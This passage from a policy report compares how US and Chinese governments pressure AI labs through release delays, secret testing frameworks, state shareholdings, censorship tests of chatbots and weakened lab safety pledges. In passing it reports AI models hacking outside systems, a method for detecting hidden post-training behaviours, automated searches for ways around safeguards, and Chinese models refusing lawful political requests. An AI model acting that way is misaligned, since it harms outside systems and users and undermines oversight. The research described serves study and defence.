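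Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That was legally correct, since no agency had issued an order. But OpenAI had to choose between a short delay and the possible consequences of refusing, and it had just seen an example of them. It also judged that GPT-5.6 fell below the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, so the government was asking for more caution than OpenAI's own rules required.

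### Who chooses the customers

In July CNBC reported that the restriction on GPT-5.6 was becoming a general practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which companies could use their strongest hacking models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got access to new models. That week the administration had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws. One person said it would put the White House in charge of approving companies.

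The White House denied the report. An official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to the version republished in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC named neither this official nor the sources for the original claim. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeated the report and the denial without adding a source.

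The denial is true in that no statute requires a lab to get White House approval. But it is hard to believe as a description of June, because Altman had told his staff in writing that the government was approving customers. Officials also have a legal reason to insist on the word "voluntary", because admitting to an approval system that Congress never authorised would help any company that wanted to sue over it.

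The claim about Gold Eagle is weaker because the clearinghouse had existed for only a few days and the sources were describing what it would do. Their account is evidence that there was a plan and that people who knew of it were alarmed, but not that the White House went on to choose customers for later models.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The June order required officials to develop, by August, a voluntary process for testing advanced models. On 3 August the White House said the process was ready but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Fortune (2026) reported that staff went through the process the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies agreed to it.

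According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would review a model for 30 days before release, with officials from several agencies taking part. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. It was unclear how the government would choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

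Companies that were not at the meeting did not know what the framework required. Smaller labs complained, and developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, thought this gap would favour the large companies. A coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published, but by 10 September the White House had still not done so (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

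Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued federal agencies for the records, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government quickly released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the speed but found the pages revealed very little. The White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

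There is a reasonable case for keeping part of such a framework secret, because a published list of the hacking tests a model must pass would help people get around them. That does not explain why the timetable, the rules for choosing trusted partners and the consequences for a lab that declines are also secret. China is more open on this point, since a start-up there can read how many test questions its chatbot must answer acceptably before the CAC will register it. American start-ups can't read their government's framework, even though the government calls it voluntary.

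Secrecy also makes it harder to tell technical judgments from political ones. In November the Associated Press wrote that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. The headline of the PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), mentioned concerns about the centre's independence. If the centre advises delaying a model, outsiders will now find it harder to know whether that advice came from its test results or from the White House.

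### How a request works without a law

A request has force when the official making it controls something the lab needs. The two governments control different things:

| What the lab needs | In China, officials can | In the United States, officials can |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Steer state customers to a rival | Stop buying, or designate the lab a supply chain risk |
| Permission to sell | Stall the lab's CAC filing | Send an is-informed letter |
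| Chips | Discourage orders, or approve imports for chosen companies | Do little to a lab buying chips at home |
| Capital | Block a foreign investor or buyer | Frighten investors with a public dispute |
| Reputation | Announce a summons or an investigation | Criticise the lab publicly, as they did with Anthropic |
| Personal freedom | Refuse travel to staff and some of their relatives | Do little without a criminal case |

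The official does not have to link the request to any of these. Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding a model back for two weeks would cost a lab $100 million and that an order like the one Anthropic received would cost it $500 million. A lab that cared only about money should agree to wait whenever it thinks refusing carries more than a 20% chance of such an order. A single recent order can raise the lab's estimate of that chance. The June letter probably made every later request from Washington more persuasive, whether or not anyone at the Commerce Department intended it to.

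In May, people at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with a White House effort on AI security. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), they felt they needed to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same day.

Officials can also offer rewards. Since July 2025 the administration has run a programme to promote exports of American AI systems. Companies chosen for it get faster reviews of their export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A lab that hopes to join therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the department that can also forbid its exports.

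Labs that cooperate early may still come under pressure. The Decoder writes that Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government to find weaknesses in Fable, and that officials raised no objection when it announced the planned release. The June letter still followed. OpenAI had briefed officials for a month and still got Lutnick's call. When several agencies can each object, a lab can't be sure that one agency's approval is enough, and that uncertainty encourages caution.

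### Penalties on companies and on people

Most American penalties fall on the company. Anthropic's shareholders bore most of the cost of its disputes with the government, while its executives could still travel, give interviews and sue. The Commerce Department threatened criminal charges in June, but prosecutors would have had to prove them in open court before anyone went to prison. A lab can also obey an order while contesting its legality, which largely removes the personal risk.

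In China, the reported penalties can fall on an individual before any hearing. A founder who loses permission to travel can't share the loss with investors, and the company can't make up for it with money. If the restriction covers a spouse and children, the founder also has to consider how refusing would affect them. A board might well accept a $100 million fine on principle, but it is much harder to ask one engineer to accept, for the company's sake, that their family can't leave the country.

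Who the government contacts also affects who inside the lab decides. OpenAI's leadership could consider the GPT-5.6 request and answer for the company. Chinese agencies that deal directly with researchers can get what they want without the lab making a decision, much as Chinese officials allegedly worked through one Zoom employee.

The reported purpose of China's travel restrictions was to stop technology and talent from reaching the United States. Nobody has reported that Chinese agencies withheld travel permission to punish a lab for refusing a request. But officials could use the same power for other purposes, and the people affected know this.

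### Sources, motives and denials

People who leak to reporters have their own motives. Washington officials had fought for weeks over how strict the June order should be. By the end of the month the dispute had spread to Trump's allies in the technology industry, and David Sacks warned on X that restricting access to the best American models risked undercutting Trump's strategy (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Someone on Sacks's side would have had reason to tell a reporter that the White House was "dictating" access. An opponent, such as the source who told Axios that the government acted only because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, would have had reason to call the intervention routine caution.

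Sources' motives are harder to guess in China, where talking to a foreign reporter about state controls is dangerous. A source who takes that risk may be angry about the controls. But a leak can also suit the authorities, since engineers who read that the government is restricting their colleagues' families may cancel their own plans without anyone telling them to. Readers can therefore infer less about a report's accuracy from a source's anonymity in China than in the United States.

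China's commerce ministry said it was not aware of the restrictions on Manus's founders, and the White House said it did not approve releases. Both denials were easy to make, and neither speaker would have faced a penalty for being wrong.

A company's concessions are better evidence of government pressure than either side's account. OpenAI had wanted to sell its strongest model widely, but launched it to about 20 companies while competitors were catching up. A company does not usually accept that because of a suggestion it feels free to ignore. OpenAI's behaviour therefore supports Altman's memo over the White House's description, even though nobody has published a written request.

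Chinese labs' behaviour is harder to use in this way. An engineer who stays at home or a founder who declines a conference invitation leaves no trace. Chip purchases are more visible, and the reports describe buyers hesitating, asking questions and continuing to order. This suggests that the guidance was real but that the companies did not treat it as final.

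## Studies of ownership and party organisations, and tests of models

Press reports cover one lab or one request at a time, so they can't show how typical each case is. Some researchers have tried to overcome this limitation by tracing who owns shares in Chinese AI companies and what rights the shares carry. Others have asked Chinese and American models the same political questions and counted the refusals.

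### Party organisations

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the organisation has a smaller formal role. It is supposed to see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and help the business develop, but it has no vote on company decisions.

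The Party reported that 1.88 million private companies, or 73.1% of the total, had Party organisations at the end of 2017. That implies a total of about 2.6 million, but China had more than 25 million registered private companies, so the Party must have left out most small firms. The figure also doesn't separate technology companies from other businesses. These gaps hardly matter for AI labs, since a company with hundreds of Chinese engineers almost certainly employs the three Party members needed to form an organisation. But if nearly every large company has a Party organisation, having one can't explain why one company gives way to officials and another resists.

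Party membership seems to be less common among the industry's leaders. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, counts seven members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. Only one of the seven is a chief executive, and the others are officials and laboratory directors.

Other ties are much more common. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) cites Milhaupt and Zheng's finding that all but five of the founders or controllers of China's top 100 private companies had formal ties to the party-state. Those ties include seats in the national legislature and its advisory body, which do not require Party membership. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and the online retailer JD.com have all held such seats.

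### Stakes of one per cent

The Party proposed special management shares in 2013 for restructured state media companies, and the state later extended them to technology firms. According to Cheng and Lim, the shares often let the holder veto critical decisions, such as the direction of investment and the choice of executives. Many also come with a board seat.

The usual buyer is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up. An entity owned by the fund paid 600,000 yuan (about $82,000) for 1% of a Tencent subsidiary, according to The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit*. State-backed investors had already taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. That price values the Tencent subsidiary at only about $8 million, so the fund was plainly buying a position inside the company rather than a share of its profits. The CAC also registers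 a company's chatbots while having an interest in the fund that may sit on a subsidiary's board.

Cheng and Lim describe these shares but do not count them. Counting them would be hard because a company register lists who owns 1% but not necessarily the special rights that the owner negotiated.

### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim tested the common view that Chinese AI companies are instruments of the state. They read corporate documents, procurement contracts and policy papers on 15 companies that the government had named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. As of December 2024, state ownership of these companies averaged 6.17%.

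Ten of the 15 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state equity. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, had 41.6%, and without it the average falls to about 3.6%. Cheng and Lim write that three companies had state equity, but their table lists five. The figures mostly cover parent companies, so they omit a special management share in a Tencent subsidiary and put Tencent's state ownership at zero.

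A minority stake can give the state influence over a company. The state-owned phone company China Mobile holds about 12% of iFlytek, a speech technology company. In return for the investment, iFlytek created a strategy committee with at least one member nominated by China Mobile. China Mobile also has seats on iFlytek's board and supervisory board. At Ping An, an insurer, the chairman of a state shareholder that owns 5.29% of the company sits on the strategy committee. Ping An disclosed that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions. Cheng and Lim treat this as a sign that the committee matters, but company reports often include such sentences. Outsiders also don't know whether the state's representative ever wanted something that the other members opposed.

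Cheng and Lim found that local governments, as regulators, rely more on rewards than on punishment. They offer subsidies, tax relief and land, and they sometimes relax enforcement in new fields. As a buyer, the state restricts what companies may do with government data, so many firms develop products with public data, synthetic data or their own data instead.

This last finding bears on *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led Chinese governments to buy more facial recognition systems, and that the companies with these contracts went on to innovate more, including for commercial customers. Cheng and Lim doubt that free access to government data explains this success. The contracts they studied do set limits on paper, but Beraja and colleagues measured what companies went on to produce, and a contract can help a company in other ways, such as by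 paying for its research.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". This is a convincing correction to the idea that Beijing runs these companies through its shares. It is a weaker argument that the companies are free, because a founder may cooperate without being told to if a city pays for the company's computers. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents don't capture every channel of influence, and they did not set out to measure outcomes.

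### Who owns the newer labs

The National Champions list predates DeepSeek and Moonshot. WireScreen covers them and three other start-ups, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), using ownership records from August 2026. It traces each shareholder to its own owners, so if a city owned 40% of a fund that owned 10% of a lab, the city's share of the lab would count as 4%.

None of the 13 direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen found that 18 government bodies have a combined economic interest of 18.1% through funds that are shareholders. The national pension fund has the largest interest, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau at 2.7%. A pension fund that invests through a partnership does not normally tell the lab what to build. At Zhipu, government bodies hold 4.9% and Tsinghua University a further 3.5%.

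China's national AI fund was finalising talks to invest in DeepSeek before the company's first outside funding round, according to The Wire China. The fund invested in June, but its stake was only 0.28%. On the reported terms, it was the only outside investor with a vote, while commercial investors such as Tencent accepted non-voting shares and a five-year lock-up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had an 81.6% interest in the company, so the fund could not outvote him. Its vote would matter mainly if it came with other rights, such as access to information, and none has been reported.

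DeepSeek took more state-linked money in November, when its second round raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. According to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the round's investors hold their stakes through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile and an entity under the state-linked broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7% of the money, for an indirect stake of about 1.3% each. China Telecom also took part. If Liang neither bought nor sold shares, his interest would have fallen to roughly 68%, still enough to control the company. It is unclear from the records whether the new investors can vote.

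| Company | State holding | Rights attached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, after the June round | 0.28%, held by the national AI fund | Reportedly the only outside vote |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, spread over 18 bodies behind funds | No direct shareholding |
| Tencent subsidiary | 1% special management share | Such shares usually carry a veto or a board seat |
| iFlytek | 13.25% | Board, supervisory board and strategy committee seats for China Mobile |
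| Intel, August 2025 | About 9.9% | No board seat; the government votes with the board on most matters |

The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the power it gives the state. A 1% stake in a subsidiary can carry a veto, but the state's largest stake in a young lab carried no direct vote.

### Whether state investors change decisions

To show that state investors change what a lab does, a researcher would need to compare the lab's decisions before and after they invested, and with those of similar labs without state investors. Neither Cheng and Lim nor WireScreen attempted this. A statistical comparison would hardly be possible with five young start-ups, several of which took state money within months of each other.

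Better evidence comes from private equity. The economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran an experiment with Chinese fund managers and investors who together handled nearly $1 trillion. They rated invented profiles of partners, knowing the ratings would influence which real partners they met. On average, private fund managers gave lower ratings to investors with government ties, and the most successful managers disliked those ties most. Further surveys pointed to political interference in decisions as the main reason. The experiment measured what managers expect, not what officials do after investing, but these managers work in a market full of state money and are well placed to judge.

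A strong correlation between state shares and obedience would not show that one causes the other, because state funds prefer to back companies that are already succeeding and already follow policy. China Mobile bought into DeepSeek after the lab had become famous, so if a study next year found DeepSeek unusually helpful to Beijing, the new shareholders would not necessarily be the reason. Ownership records are more useful for showing where officials have a foothold and for ruling out crude claims, such as that the state controls Moonshot through its 18.1% stake. Owning shares in a company is not the same as giving it orders, and officials can also give orders to companies in which the state holds no shares, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June.

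An essay in The Asset describes the Chinese system as "platform state capitalism", in which the government attracts companies with subsidies, sets the rules for dealings between them and then makes it hard for them to leave. The Manus case fits the last part of this description well, because Beijing stopped the sale even though the government had no reported stake in the company.

### Washington as an investor

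The US government also became a shareholder in August 2025, when it took about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded the company. It accepted a passive role, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the board on most matters. These terms give it less formal power over Intel than the Chinese government has over the Tencent subsidiary. But the president could put pressure on Intel without a board seat. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, though the executive kept his job after meeting him.

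That month Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China, in return for export licences. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25%. The government then imposed this as a tariff on chips passing through the United States, possibly because the Constitution forbids taxing exports. Neither company sued over the original 15%, and both had billions of dollars in sales to gain. The arrangement let officials sell licences under an export control meant to protect security. A lab that needed a licence for its model might receive a similar offer.

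None of these companies is an AI lab. The Trump administration has reportedly discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other major labs before their initial public offerings, according to The Wire China. The Chinese fund's talks with DeepSeek ended in an investment, but it is unclear whether anything came of the American talks. A government stake in OpenAI would raise a problem that already exists in China, because the government would also decide on the company's export licences and defence contracts.

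### Asking models about Chinese politics

Tests of models give firmer numbers than studies of ownership because anyone with access to a model can repeat them. The most careful early study is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025, and asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media.

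When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai, 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

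The US government has run its own tests through the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the national standards institute. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). A later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found that its answers matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*).

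CAISI had an interest in the results of its tests. The president had instructed it, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick responded to the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". But its findings agree with those of academics who had no such instruction, so politics probably did not distort the basic result.

Outside politics, the differences in refusal rates can be small. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's refusals clustered on subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested ten models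 against China's own content rules and found that Chinese and foreign models refused at different rates in every category except discrimination.

### Separating state rules from training data

A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its developer trained it to, or because the Chinese internet it learned from contains little about it. Censors shape both, but only the developer's choice shows that officials have leverage over the lab. Researchers have tried several ways to tell these explanations apart.

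Pan and Xu compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. Every model refused more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the training text were the whole explanation, each model should have refused much more in Chinese than in English. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese models behaved much more like American ones. That counts against explanations based on weak technology or different customers. It is less decisive against censored training data, because Chinese censors remove sensitive subjects and leave harmless ones, which would produce the same pattern. The refusals are better evidence against that explanation, because a model trained on no text about Liu Xiaobo would probably invent an answer, while an apology suggests that someone taught it to decline.

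Release dates also suggest that the rules may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 generative AI measures took effect, and the others came out afterwards. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM also had academic origins, so this one model can't show whether the rules made the difference. They describe their study as observational and don't claim to prove that the rules caused the refusals.

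A newer experiment removes many of these complications by changing only the place names in a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in Chinese, American and invented cities. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in America and 28.5% of those set in invented places. General caution can't explain the difference, since each model was given the same requests in all three settings.

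The pattern also resembles Chinese censorship in what it targets. Earlier research on social media had found that censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead people to act together. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in *support* of the government. But they refused about 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, which is stricter than the earlier research would predict. Labs may be overcautious because refusing too much rarely gets a company into trouble with the CAC.

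In the same study, Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models as groups and found an extra gap of 18.4 percentage points on political requests. The eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and about a quarter of those divisions gave a gap at least that large. Leaving out two American models reduced the gap to about zero. The study therefore provides weaker evidence for claims about "Chinese models" in general than for the finding that particular Chinese models treat China differently.

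Models also vary in how they avoid questions. In this study, 23% of the political answers in Chinese dodged the request without an outright refusal, often by pointing the user to official channels, compared with only about 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with pictures, based on 21,708 trials of nine models that can interpret images. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that favoured the official account. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, outright refusals fell while answers favouring the official account became more common, so counting refusals alone would suggest that Qwen was becoming freer. Stricter rules are only one possible explanation for the shift, because the generations also differed in size and design.

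Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Developers first train a base model on vast amounts of text, then teach it how to respond to people in a stage called post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared a Qwen model's internal activity before and after post-training. The two versions differed sharply on prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects but not on ordinary ones, and Meta's Llama 2 did not show the same pattern. This suggests that the sensitivity entered after base training, when the developer has most control, but it does not establish that the developer intended it.

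The most direct evidence is the regulator's own account of an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, quoted by Pan and Xu. According to the CAC, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive material. The CAC had every reason to advertise its success, but this is an official record of labs changing their systems during the campaign. Together with the filing rules, it makes state pressure a much better explanation than training data alone, though the share due to each remains unknown.

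### Chinese influence on American models, and American influence

Beijing can affect an American model without any leverage over the lab that built it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports a study in Nature that found traces of Chinese state media in widely used training data. After the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 items of state-scripted news, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. They also asked Claude Opus the same political questions in Chinese and English, and reviewers judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time.

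American labs may also be applying foreign speech laws on their own initiative. Osmonbekov describes tests of ten models by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five restrictive countries and 14% of those about five freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump.

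Some data from these studies bear on whether Washington influences what American models say, although the studies were not designed to measure this. In the place-name experiment, American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of those set in Washington or Atlanta, so they showed no sign of protecting the American government by refusing to help its critics. The test would not have detected subtler effects, such as a more favourable description of American foreign policy.

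An order Trump issued in July 2025 gives researchers more reason to measure this. It told federal agencies to buy only models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Officials would decide what counted as neutral, and a lab that wanted government customers might adjust its models' answers to satisfy them. Researchers could test for this by asking successive versions of a model the same questions about American politics and checking whether the answers moved towards the administration's positions. They would also need to test models from countries where the order does not apply, because changes in public debate and training data could also shift the answers.

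### From content rules to other demands

Censorship that a lab trains into a model does not always carry over to a new model trained on the first one's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports on a test by CTGT, an American AI company, which trained a new model on the answers of a DeepSeek model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it had an interest in the result because it sells customised models.

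A censored answer also doesn't show that a lab would obey every demand. Content rules are public, apply to every rival and include a test that labs must pass before launch. Following them hurts a lab much less than losing the Chinese market would. A secret demand for one lab's unreleased weights would have none of these features. Other evidence suggests that the same companies are more selective about which official requests they follow. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's, and Alibaba kept trying to buy Nvidia chips despite official guidance, while both were filtering political answers.

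The tests do, however, give some evidence of what a lab can be made to do. No American court has yet ruled on an order to retrain a model, but Chinese labs already retrain their chatbots routinely to satisfy officials. A Chinese lab would therefore find it harder to argue that newly requested changes were technically impossible, though it could still object to their purpose.

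## Whether a lab's safety commitments can withstand its government

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise to test, limit, delay or withhold a model. Labs in both countries made such promises in 2024, before either government had put heavy pressure on them over advanced models. Few of the promises had legal force, so their value depends on what a lab does when its government wants something different.

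### What the labs promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to publish how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed, and so did one Chinese lab, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. At the end of 2025, METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, counted 12 companies with a framework, none of them Chinese.

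In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise to stop at any particular level of danger. The alliance's secretariat is in a think tank under the industry ministry, so the alliance is unlikely to help a member resist that ministry. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI released the closest Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks, but it does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

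Under the American frameworks, a lab names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and adds safeguards once a model comes close to having it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades abilities as "high" or "critical", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". By 2025, both had escape clauses. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

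### Anthropic's revision

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

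Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and a single company could not meet some of the highest requirements. For the third, it cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

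Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one careful lab stopped development alone, the least careful labs would set the pace. In an appendix, it promises to do more if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

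Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the commitments the company had abandoned. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic staff saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on rivals adopting one too. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. But it could have made its new argument about competitors in 2023, so the revision is fair evidence that a lab may drop a promise to stop alone before having to act on it.

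The Pentagon had no visible part in the change to Anthropic's safety policy, although Anthropic published the revision on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates one of the new policy's goals to 19 February, five days earlier, and the two restrictions Hegseth wanted removed were contract terms, not part of the policy. Anthropic complained that Washington had done too little about safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China use the race between them to argue against safety rules, and a government can weaken a lab's commitments this way without asking the lab to break them.

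Other labs loosened their usage restrictions without any known government order. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives explained the new principles partly by citing global competition for AI leadership.

### How well the labs kept their promises in 2026

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of overall progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models improve as if they had nine times the computing power. A year at double the pace would bring two years of growth, equivalent to 81 times the computing power (9 × 9).

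On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a document dated a day earlier the company said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's direction and the second a single model. But a threshold that depends on a forecast gives the company a lot of room to decide when its obligations begin.

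Under the 2026 policy, meeting the threshold requires new security research, detailed logs of AI development and an outside review of the company's published risk reports. The policy does not require a pause, but Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

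Nine months after giving up its promise to delay training, Anthropic delayed a training run. The delay is evidence of caution, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. But no rule required the delay, so Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

The company usually assesses its own compliance. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted small lapses, such as finishing some tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2026 it recorded that it had met a goal early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. It had compared the system with its programme that rewards outsiders for finding such weaknesses. METR has also reviewed several of its risk reports.

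The public evidence on OpenAI is less favorable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No outsider is known to have had comparable access to a Chinese lab, so nobody can say how well the signatories of the December 2024 commitments have kept them.

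### Five kinds of commitment

A government can force a lab to go beyond its safety commitments or forbid it to keep them. The power it would use depends on the commitment.

| Commitment | What Beijing could use | Chinese case | What Washington could use | American case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse certain uses | Content rules to force refusals; security laws to forbid them | 360 strengthened its political filters, 2025 | Supply chain risk designation or a priority order to forbid them | The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
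| Withhold a model | A stalled filing or export rules to force it | None known | An is-informed letter to force it; a priority order to forbid it | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
| Pause training | Control over chip imports | None known for safety | No clear power to order a pause; rarely used powers over computing to prevent one | None known |
| Let outsiders test | Filing tests to force it; secrecy and data rules to keep foreigners out | Registered public chatbots | Licences and contracts to encourage it; export controls to keep foreigners out | Anthropic's promises to officials, June 2026 |
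| Publish findings | Secrecy law and the rule on software flaws to forbid it | None known for a safety finding | Classification to forbid it; state laws to require some of it | None known for a suppressed finding |

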